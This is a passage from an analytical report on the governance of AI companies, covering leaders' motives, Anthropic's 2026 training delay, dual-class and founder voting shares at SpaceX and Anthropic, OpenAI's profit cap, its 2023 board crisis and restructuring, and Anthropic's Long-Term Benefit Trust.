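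Altman has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, a startup incubator he used to run. He also said he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it began and later gave employees equity interests worth several times as much. This is some evidence that he was not mainly trying to get rich from OpenAI, but it doesn't show what he wanted instead. Before drawing conclusions from a leader's lack of shares, an official should check for indirect holdings, investments in companies that do business with his own, and any understanding that he will receive shares later.

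A fine on the company is also less effective against a leader who owns no shares, whatever his motives. The founder of the example company would bear 2% of a fine through his shares, while a chief executive with no shares would lose nothing directly. That chief executive might still worry that the board would dismiss him over the fine. OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, though for other reasons.

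Anthropic's co-founders still own shares in the company, which makes the AI model Claude, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that they had all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If the founder of the example company made the same pledge and the company then paid a $1 billion fine, his shares would lose $20 million in value, of which $16 million would have gone to charity and $4 million to him. The pledge would make the fine one-fifth as painful if he cares only about what he keeps, but would make no difference if he cares just as much about the causes he supports.

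Such a pledge is good evidence that someone does not want to spend his whole fortune on himself, but poor evidence that he doesn't want power. He can keep his votes until he hands over the shares, and large donations bring influence and gratitude. The founder of the example company would also still have $4 billion.

### Limits that a leader accepts

Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also said it would experiment with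 a 14-day wait after training each new model that advances the frontier, before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought this was probably a slight underestimate and noted that the company's research would continue during the delay. The 14-day wait should have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland expected it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026)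 used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days.

These estimates concern how much safer the delay makes the world, but an official judging Amodei's motives needs to know how much Anthropic gave up, since a leader can make a real sacrifice that achieves very little. Here, though, the small effect is a reason to doubt that Anthropic gave up a full six weeks of its lead, because its researchers could keep improving their methods while they waited.

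The delay is consistent with both a sincere commitment to safety and a wish for profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asked them to say so to the companies they had turned down. He hopes this will push rivals to become safer, but the practices also help Anthropic hire people its rivals want. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when a reputation for care might have reassured investors or a delay might have worried them.

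In the essay, Amodei also argued that a company can raise the industry's standards more effectively if it is ahead, though he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field. A leader who believes this could in good conscience slow down one month and race the next. An official could not easily tell such a leader apart from one who simply wanted to win and used the argument to justify it.

Amodei's requests to governments are more informative than the delay. He called for laws that would let the government block both the release and the training of a dangerous model, which would take some of the most important decisions away from him. But he gives up little until such a law passes, and it would also slow down his competitors. One test of his commitment would be whether Anthropic still supported a bill after legislators had made it stricter than he proposed. Voluntary limits are also better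 evidence once someone else can enforce them, because until then a leader can cancel them when they become inconvenient.

### The case that profit explains most of it

Many people think this search for hidden motives is unnecessary because AI companies behave like other businesses. They need enormous sums, and their investors expect a return. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Musk and Altman agreed on this one point. Musk told OpenAI in 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately". The story added that people still dispute how much profit mattered in OpenAI's transformation, but that high costs plainly limited the company's choices.

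Control can also be a way to make money. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to the same story. If Musk had obtained his majority in 2017 and it had shrunk to 15%, as he said his Tesla stake did, it would have been worth about $128 billion. On this view, the 2017 talks were an argument about how to divide a future fortune, and everyone spoke of the good of humanity because it helped their side. This fits Goshen and Hamdani's theory that founders fight for control because they expect their plans to make exceptional profits.

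Acts that look generous can also serve a company's profits. In *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham wondered whether companies that give students free access to AI are being altruistic. A reader replied that Adobe had given them free Photoshop at college, and that 20 years later they were still paying for it every month. Idealism among a company's researchers doesn't show that its leader shares it, either. Nottingham had doubts about the view that AI companies are driven by profit, because fewer than 100 people may have the skills to lead the most advanced research, and many of them won't simply join whoever pays most. But a company that wants profit also has good reason to please these people.

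An official can sensibly start by assuming that a leader wants profit. That assumption explains most of what AI companies do, and it is a reason to keep fines. It explains less well why Musk would insist on a title he said he hated, or ask for Tesla votes that carried no extra profit. It also describes companies better than individuals. A founder who needs investors' money will run a profitable business whatever he wants for himself, so his own wishes may show only on the rare occasions when being first matters more to him than the money at risk.

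### Rules that work for more than one motive

After asking all five questions, an official will often still be unsure what the leader wants. Suppose the official overseeing the example company thinks there is a 70% chance that its founder would run the safety test to avoid a large fine, and a 30% chance that he would pay almost anything to be first. A rule that relies on the fine alone has a 30% chance of failing, and collecting more diaries and emails may not reduce that chance much.

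It would be better to add a penalty that both kinds of founder would hate. One candidate is a threat to the founder's position. A founder who loves control will dread losing it, and one who loves money will want to keep the job that lets him protect and increase his fortune. Even that threat may not deter a founder who believes that the world's safety depends on his winning. To stop him, the law would need a way to prevent the release itself. But such measures also burden leaders who would have complied to avoid a modest fine, and officials can misuse them.

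Leaders could also easily manipulate rules that depended on their apparent motives. If a regulator treated founders more leniently after they pledged to give away their shares, more founders would make pledges, and the pledges would be weaker evidence of their motives.

A leader's motives also matter only while he is in charge. Whoever inherits or buys control of an AI company may want different things from its founder, and the same rules will have to restrain them. Altman and his co-founders therefore had a practical reason for asking Musk what would happen when he died.

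## How founders keep voting control of AI companies

The founder of the example company owns 2% of it and casts 51% of the votes. Founders usually create a gap like this with dual-class shares, keeping shares that carry ten votes each and selling one-vote shares to the public. Some companies also issue shares with no votes, and Anthropic has given its founders a single share that always has 50.1% of the votes. These details matter to regulators because they determine whether anyone inside a company can stop a leader who wants to skip a safety test.

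### Votes and money at stake

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of a company, and each of his shares has k votes while every other share has one. His votes are proportional to kf and everyone else's to 1 − f, so he has a majority if kf > 1 − f, or equivalently if f > 1/(k + 1). With one vote per share, he needs more than half of the equity. With ten votes per share he needs more than one-eleventh, or about 9.1%, and with 20 he needs more than about 4.8%. In the example company, each of the founder's shares must have 51 votes.

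A founder's extra-vote shares usually turn into ordinary ones when he sells them, so he loses votes, but much more slowly than he reduces his financial stake. A founder with ten-vote shares and 30% of the equity has 81% of the votes. If he sells two-thirds of his shares, he has 10% of the equity but still has 53% of the votes, so nobody can outvote him. He now bears ten cents of every dollar the company loses instead of thirty.

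Voteless shares lower the threshold further. If a fraction n of the equity has no votes, the founder needs only (1 − n)/(k + 1) of the equity for a majority. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, about 45% of the shares are voteless, so founders can hold a majority of the votes with ten-vote shares amounting to 5% of the company. The company can also pay employees in voteless shares indefinitely without weakening its founders' control.

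### Four companies compared

Companies disclose who holds their votes in the prospectus they file before going public and in the proxy statement they send shareholders before each annual meeting. The figures below for Meta and Alphabet are approximate and based on their 2025 proxy statements. SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026, and their figures come from their prospectuses, press reports on those prospectuses, and calculations from the share counts.

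| Company | Founders' votes | Founders' equity | Who can remove the chief executive | When the special votes end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 61% | 14% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | No set date; a share loses them on most transfers |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52% | 6% in ten-vote shares, plus voteless shares | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | No set date; a share loses them on most transfers or after its holder dies |
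| SpaceX | Elon Musk, 82% | 46%, including shares he has yet to earn | Holders of ten-vote shares, so in practice Musk | No set date; a share loses them on most transfers outside the family |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1% through one share and about 57% in all | 10% | The board, most of which a trust elects | When fewer than three co-founders have remained for 90 days |

The boards of Meta and Alphabet can dismiss their chief executives, but the founders can vote out the directors at the next annual meeting. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder. The founders, Page and Brin, can overrule him if they agree, since neither has a majority of the votes alone. An official who wanted to influence Alphabet's decisions would therefore need to know what all three men want.

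Founders can also keep control without special shares. In a 2026 funding round, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek required most investors to put their money into a partnership managed by its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, according to press reports quoted in *Public Company, Private Control* (Epstein, 2026). The only exception was a state investment fund, which invested directly and has voting rights.

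### SpaceX

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired Musk's company xAI, and sold shares to the public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering, or 84.4% counting 350 million shares he had options to buy. Most of Musk's shares are Class B, which have ten votes each, while the public bought Class A shares, which have one.

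Unlike the founder of the example company, Musk also has a lot of money at stake. Judging by the share counts, he owns 46.4% of SpaceX, or 40.5% without 1.3 billion shares that he has not yet earned. He will earn a billion of these only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, the highest of them $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market values and on data centres in space. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that he can already vote all 1.3 billion shares. They carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company.

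Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds more than 90% of them. Public pension funds complained in a letter to the company that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to lose his job (Fortune, 2026).

Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. On a board of eight, that is five directors. This rule would matter most if Musk sold much of his stake. He would lose his majority of all the votes at about 12% of the equity, but he could still run the company through the Class B vote. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, or 3.6% of SpaceX. If they kept them, Musk would need only slightly more than that to outvote them within the class. He could sell more than nine-tenths of his holding, keep less than 4% of the company, and still choose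 most of the board and block his own removal.

He might not need to keep any of the shares he has earned. While he remained an employee, he could control the board with the 1.3 billion unearned shares alone, because they far outnumber the Class B shares that belong to other people.

Musk can also transfer Class B shares to family members and certain trusts, and the shares keep their extra votes. Epstein noted that the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to the lack of a meaningful sunset clause, a rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event.

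Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue him, but Texas law lets SpaceX, a Texas corporation, make this difficult. Only shareholders who together own at least 3% of SpaceX can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf against its leaders. At the offering price of $135 a share, 3% is about $53 billion of stock. A federal court has enforced a similar threshold at another Texas company.

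Shareholders who meet the threshold must prove that a director or officer breached a duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. They must sue in a specialised Texas business court, or go to arbitration if that court will not take the case. They give up the right to a jury and cannot sue as a group unless the company agrees.

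SpaceX also limits what shareholders can put to a vote. A shareholder making any proposal other than a board nomination must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% combined, so none of them can meet this requirement without asking him.

These restrictions apply to shareholders and do not stop a regulator, an attorney general or an injured member of the public from suing SpaceX. But shareholder lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, so officials may learn less about how SpaceX makes decisions if shareholders sue less often. The Texas rules also give legislators a reason to write safety duties precisely, because shareholders could more easily prove that a director knowingly broke a law requiring a particular test than one requiring reasonable care.

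### Anthropic's founder share

Before going public, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The class consists of one Class F share, owned by a company that the co-founders own together. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally and no economic rights, so its holders receive no profits from it. Issuing more stock does not dilute its voting power.

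Anthropic's general shareholder vote elects only three of its seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), and a trust elects the other four. So although the co-founders can outvote every other shareholder on most questions, they cannot choose most of the board or protect Dario Amodei from it.

The co-founders must also agree among themselves. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same way as the public's Class A votes. If public shareholders vote 70 to 30 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes split 70 to 30 as well, and the proposal passes. This gives each co-founder a reason to compromise, because public shareholders decide the outcome if the co-founders deadlock.

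The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven are members of their joint company for 90 days, so four could leave without ending the arrangement. If the remaining three decided by majority, two people could control half of the votes. The share has no time limit, so it could last for decades.

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reported that a block of 846.8 million shares was about 5% of the company, which would put the co-founders' combined stake at about 10% and Amodei's at about 1.4%. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, put Amodei's stake at about 2% in August and described it as one of the smallest for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

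The co-founders' ordinary shares give them some votes on top of the 50.1%. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, in shares with no vote on general matters. The company's own charitable fund holds about 5% more, also in non-voting shares. Ordinary shares therefore make up at most about two-thirds of the company, and the co-founders own roughly 15% of them. This adds about seven percentage points, bringing their total to about 57% of the votes.

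Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Once they have, they will own about 2% of the company and still have about 52% of the votes. The ratio of their voting share to their equity share will rise from nearly six to about 26. Lichtenberg reported that the co-founders could keep their say in the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. If all seven did so, they would together own 0.2% of the company and bear 0.2% of any loss in its value.

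With ordinary ten-vote shares, 2% of the equity would give the co-founders only about 17% of the votes, so they would have had to choose between generosity and control. The Class F share lets them have both. They may have wanted this because they enjoy being in charge or because they feared that profit-seeking shareholders would abandon the company's mission. An official cannot tell which reason applies from the design of the share.

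### The dispute over founder control

Law professors and economists have debated dual-class shares mainly from the investors' point of view. Bebchuk and Kastiel, whose work on founders with small stakes is part of the model for the example company, argued against permanent control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accepted that a founder may be the best person to lead a young company, but argued that his skills may suit it less well after ten or twenty years and that his heirs may lack them. He is also likely to sell shares over time, and so bear less of the cost of his mistakes.

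They did not expect such a founder to give up control voluntarily, even when everyone else would gain from it. If the founder of the example company resembled the average participant in the Zurich experiment, he would value control at more than $3 billion. Because he receives 2% of any rise in the company's value, a successor would have to add about $167 billion to that value before the founder's gain as a shareholder made up for his loss of control.

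Epstein writes that Bebchuk and Kastiel have made the same criticism of SpaceX, warning that Musk could sell much of his stake and keep control. The share counts support this warning, although Musk now owns far too much of the company to fit their description.

Goshen and Hamdani favor letting founders keep control, because investors who can dismiss a founder may cancel a good plan before they can judge it. Epstein gives SpaceX as an example. Musk's authority helped the company persist through years of failures and enormous costs until it built reusable rockets, whereas more conventional directors might have resisted the effort. It is a good example, but people rarely write about founders who used the same authority to pursue a plan that never worked.

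Goshen and Hamdani's argument is more convincing for founders with large stakes, because they expect the founder to profit in proportion to his shares. A founder who owns 2% of the company loses far less money on a bad plan than one who owns 40%, so he can stick with it for much longer.

Stock returns give some support to founders who want to keep voting control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who keeps data on companies' first sales of stock, studied technology companies that had listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, Lichtenberg reported. Ritter also found that 41% of all companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

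These returns do not prove that founder control made the companies better. Founders with the most promising businesses are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the companies might have done just as well if their founders had not had those votes. Three years is also too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about what happens when a founder stays too long.

Studies that follow companies for longer are less favourable to dual-class companies. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more when they went public, but this advantage tended to disappear within six to nine years, while the gap between insiders' votes and their equity tended to widen. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission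 (SEC), the American stock market regulator, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent special votes traded at a significant discount to those with a sunset clause. However, founders who accept a sunset clause may differ from those who refuse one, and only some of the companies in Jackson's sample were old enough to compare.

### Do founder-controlled companies break more rules?

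There is little direct evidence on whether a founder with secure control is more likely to break the law. The closest studies measure harm to shareholders. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity, the more chief executives were paid and the more often companies made acquisitions that destroyed value. A leader who overpays for a rival will not necessarily skip a safety test, but the same lack of supervision would allow both.

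The question would be hard to study even with good records. Researchers can count only the violations that authorities discover, and a company with few independent directors may be better at hiding them, so a raw comparison could make founders look more law-abiding than they are. It could also make them look reckless when the real difference is their industry, because founder-controlled companies are often young technology firms in areas where the law is still unsettled.

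A legislator therefore cannot cite a proven link between dual-class shares and lawbreaking. The case for intervening depends on the narrower point that the voting rules leave other shareholders unable to outvote a founder who decides to break the law.

### Time limits, ownership floors and listing rules

The most popular remedy among critics of special votes is a time limit. Bebchuk and Kastiel suggested that special votes should expire after a set period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. A founder would have time to carry out his plan, but would later have to persuade those shareholders that he should stay in control. This proposal fits the evidence on company value fairly well.

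A time limit on founders' voting control suits AI safety less well. A ten-year limit would leave Musk in control of SpaceX until 2036, and AI may have changed beyond recognition by then. With a much shorter limit, such as two years, a founder might rush to release his most ambitious model before losing control.

A clause can instead end a founder's special votes when he leaves his job or dies. Facebook proposed such a rule for Zuckerberg in 2016 as part of a plan to issue nonvoting shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth while keeping majority voting control. It dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. Such a clause keeps control of an AI company from passing to the founder's heirs, but it does not restrain the founder while he runs the company.

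An ownership floor addresses the problem of small stakes by ending a founder's special votes when their equity falls below a set level. A 10% floor would not affect Musk's control today but would end it long before his stake fell to 4%. It would also end the Anthropic co-founders' control once they carried out their pledges, so they would have to either keep billions of dollars they had promised to charity or give other shareholders the deciding votes. Legislators could count donated shares towards the floor, but that would leave the votes with people who no longer bear the losses, which the floor is meant to prevent.

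Stock exchanges could impose these terms on every company that lists. When Hong Kong's exchange began accepting dual-class companies in 2018, it capped the special shares at ten votes each, required their holders to own at least 10% of the company at listing, and ended the extra votes of anyone who died or left the board. Anthropic's Class F share would not meet Hong Kong's terms. But American exchanges compete for listings and have little reason to turn away companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

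Nasdaq, which lists both SpaceX and Anthropic, exempts a company from some of its rules if one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. One of these rules requires a majority of independent directors. SpaceX has said it will use some of these exemptions. In 1990, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rule on unequal voting rights, finding that Congress had not given the agency the power to make it. The SEC therefore probably cannot force exchanges to be stricter, and a national limit would probably need a new law.

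Index providers also have some influence, because index funds buy the shares in a published list, such as the S&P 500, and a company outside the list loses a large group of buyers. S&P closed its main American indexes to new dual-class companies in 2017 and reopened them in 2023. According to Epstein, officials from several states have since challenged Nasdaq and another index provider, FTSE Russell, for speeding up SpaceX's entry to their indexes. One concern was that index funds would have to buy the shares even if their managers objected to the voting terms.

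Excluding a company from an index has the same weakness as a fine. It lowers the share price, but a founder who values control more than money may accept the loss. If exclusion took 5% off the value of the example company, the founder would lose $1 billion, much less than the $3 billion or more that control might be worth to him. The other shareholders would lose $49 billion and still have no power to change the voting rules.

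### Would shareholders make an AI company safer?

All these remedies move power from founders to other shareholders, who may not want a safer company. In the example company, skipping the safety test brings in $0.5 billion, of which $490 million goes to shareholders other than the founder. If the law imposed no penalty, they would have a much larger financial reason to skip the test than he would. Strine also warns that stockholders press companies to keep up with less scrupulous rivals.

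Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking shareholders to be patient while it loses billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Impatient shareholders who could outvote its founders might cut safety research that produces no revenue. But they might also oppose an expensive race to build the next model, so their influence would not always make the company less safe.

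Investors do not always support directors who challenge a successful leader. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalled that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The episode shows that a board's legal right to remove a chief executive may have little effect if investors and employees want him back. It does not show that the investors chose profit over safety, because the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and people still dispute what lay behind the decision.

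Some shareholders have reasons to care about harm to other people. A pension fund that owns a small part of almost every large company would lose heavily if one AI company damaged the whole economy. It might prefer a slower and safer industry even if that reduced the returns on its AI shares. But such a fund owns only a few percent of any one company, and other shareholders may hold nothing else of much value.

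Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, also sell it computing power, and Google competes with it to build the most capable models. If every share had one vote, the two companies would together have 28% of the votes, almost three times as many as the seven co-founders. Chip makers such as Nvidia also own voteless shares, and they earn more when AI companies build more data centres. Giving these companies votes would weaken the founders' control but give more power to firms that profit from rapid growth.

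Shareholder power is more useful when the law makes unsafe conduct expensive. If the expected fine for skipping the test exceeded the $0.5 billion gain, the example company's other shareholders would want it to run the test, and with a majority of the votes they could replace a founder who refused. Legislators who plan to rely on fines therefore also have good reason to limit special votes. If they limit special votes without making dangerous releases expensive, the only result may be that shareholders who want the profits replace a founder who wants to be first.

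## Whether nonprofit boards, profit caps and trusts restrain a leader

Shareholders who can outvote a founder may want a risky release more than he does. Some AI companies have therefore given people who gain nothing from higher profits the power to overrule company leaders. OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge and limited what investors could earn, and Anthropic lets a trust choose most of its directors. The people who designed these arrangements worried mostly about the pursuit of profit, and it is less clear how well the arrangements restrain a leader who wants control or a place in history.

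### What nonprofit status takes away

A nonprofit may make profits, but it cannot pay them out to the people who run it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* that even a selfish person might start a business on those terms, because they reassure customers. For example, parents who pay a nursery in advance cannot easily prove in court that it hired worse teachers than they expected, so they will pay more if they know that the owner cannot pocket the savings.

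In their model, the entrepreneur collects the price first and chooses the quality afterwards. Lower quality saves money but also harms her in nonfinancial ways, such as by damaging her reputation or troubling her conscience. The owner of an ordinary firm keeps all the savings, while the head of a nonprofit can spend them only on perks, such as better offices and longer holidays. Each dollar spent on perks is worth only a fraction d of a dollar to her.

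Suppose cheaper teachers would save $100,000, and the entrepreneur would pay $60,000 to avoid the shame of hiring them. If she owns the firm, she gains $40,000 on balance, so she hires them. If she runs a nonprofit and d is 0.4, the savings are worth only $40,000 to her, so she keeps the good teachers. In general, the owner of an ordinary firm raises quality until c′(q) = b, where c′(q) is the cost of a little more quality and b is the discomfort of providing a little less. The head of a nonprofit raises it until d × c′(q) = b. Because d is less than one and each improvement costs more than the last, she stops at a higher quality. Glaeser and Shleifer cited research on American nursing homes, which found that for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm.

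The result holds only if the gain from cheating is money. The founder of the example company would receive $10 million as his share of the profit from skipping the safety test, but being first is worth $200 million to him, apart from any money it brings. If the company became a nonprofit and he could take nothing out of it, he would lose the $10 million and still have about 95% of his incentive to skip the test.

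Glaeser and Shleifer treated reputation as a deterrent to cheating. That is reasonable for a nursery, but a founder who wants to be known for being first may cheat for the sake of his reputation.

They also noted that nonprofit status reassures nobody if the founder can later convert the firm and collect the profits. American law restricts such conversions, but hospitals have made them. The model also implies that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because its founder could take the profits only as perks, such as nicer offices, which are worth less to them than cash. OpenAI's history roughly fits this, though its leaders cited the need to raise billions of dollars from investors, which the model leaves out.

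### A cap on investors' profits

In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors were to have lower limits. One of the first investors who put in $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have been worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

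A profit cap can make investors more careful when they are close to it. Suppose the cap is $1 billion, an investor's stake is worth $900 million, and a risky release is equally likely to double or halve that value. Without the cap, the stake would be worth $1.125 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about average returns would favour the release. With the cap, the good outcome pays $1 billion and the bad one $450 million, an average of $725 million, so the same investor would oppose it. The cap would hardly affect the decision of an investor with a $20 million stake, which is far below the limit.

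Once profits exceed the cap on investors' returns, however, the excess belongs to the nonprofit, so a $1 billion fine would come out of the nonprofit's share first. Investors would lose money only if the fine were larger than that share. A legislator who relies on fines would therefore lose the help of investors, who otherwise have the strongest financial reason to restrain the company's leader.

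The cap also did not determine who would make the decisions. Altman had no direct stake to cap. In the example company, a cap could cut the founder's $20 billion to $1 billion and still leave him with 51% of the votes.

The cap was not permanent either. The press reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let it rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years. OpenAI abolished it in October 2025.

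### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and Greg Brockman, its chairman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

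Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors named Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

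The directors had the legal power to choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not run it without its staff, who had money at stake as well as loyalties. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The investors in OpenAI's commercial arm could not vote to overrule the board, but they could withhold money that the employees were expecting.

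Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign believable. Very few companies have enough computing power for hundreds of AI researchers to continue their work, but Microsoft had it and already supplied it to OpenAI. Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's existing technology.

This weakened the directors' one remaining threat, which was to let the company fail. The New York Times reported that one of them, Helen Toner, told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if destroying OpenAI would have ended its work, but the same people would probably have continued it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise them.

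*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, builds on this episode. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies abandon social aims. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it dirty but more profitable. Each small shareholder knows that his own decision will not determine the outcome, so he feels no responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore make the company dirty themselves.

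The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. According to the Harvard chapter, this leaves a company exposed to "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others who have been promised a large part of its future profits. At OpenAI these people pressured the board as angry shareholders do elsewhere, without needing a vote. The argument fits the events of that weekend, but the employees' financial interest is hard to separate from their trust in Altman and their anger at a board that had barely explained itself. A board with better evidence and a successor ready to start might have kept more of its staff.

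The episode is also poor evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous release. Tallarita attributed the dismissal to safety concerns, but Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had caused it.

### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. Investors swapped their capped interests for ordinary stock, so an investor with, for example, a $3 billion stake and a $1 billion cap would now be able to keep all $3 billion.

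OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity gives away assets it holds for a public purpose. Both used this authority to obtain conditions. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, though it owns only about a quarter of the company. The memorandum with California also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

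Delaware's attorney general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also give notice before making significant changes to its governance. Within a year, at least two members of the foundation's board had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.

That last condition addresses a weakness in the foundation's control. When the restructuring took effect, Altman and every other member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. To dismiss the company's directors, most of the foundation's board members would have had to dismiss themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor,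 told Stokel-Walker that directors who serve on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The power to halt a release also helps only if someone uses it in time. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group of staff assesses the risks of a new model, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, so an approved release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. If the founder of the example company worked under the same rules, he could skip the test and hope that the committee heard about it too late.

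The duty to consider only the mission strongly restrains a director who is thinking about the share price, but it may not restrain one who sincerely believes humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays ahead.

### What public benefit status requires

Becoming a public benefit corporation restrains a leader much less by itself than the attorneys general's conditions do. Delaware law, under which both OpenAI and Anthropic have this status, requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but does not specify how much weight to give each. Courts will accept a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person could have approved it.

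In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone injured by the company's product can sue over the injury but cannot enforce the public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) concedes that public benefit status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

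A founder with enough votes can also abandon public benefit status. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only its board's approval and a simple majority of the votes to do so. The founder of the example company would therefore decide whether it kept the status.

Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, less than three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The status had required little of xAI, so dropping it is not evidence that the company became less careful.

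### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought public benefit status was not enough. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company. It holds a single Class T share, which brings no profits and never expires but lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The co-founders choose the other three through their Class F share.

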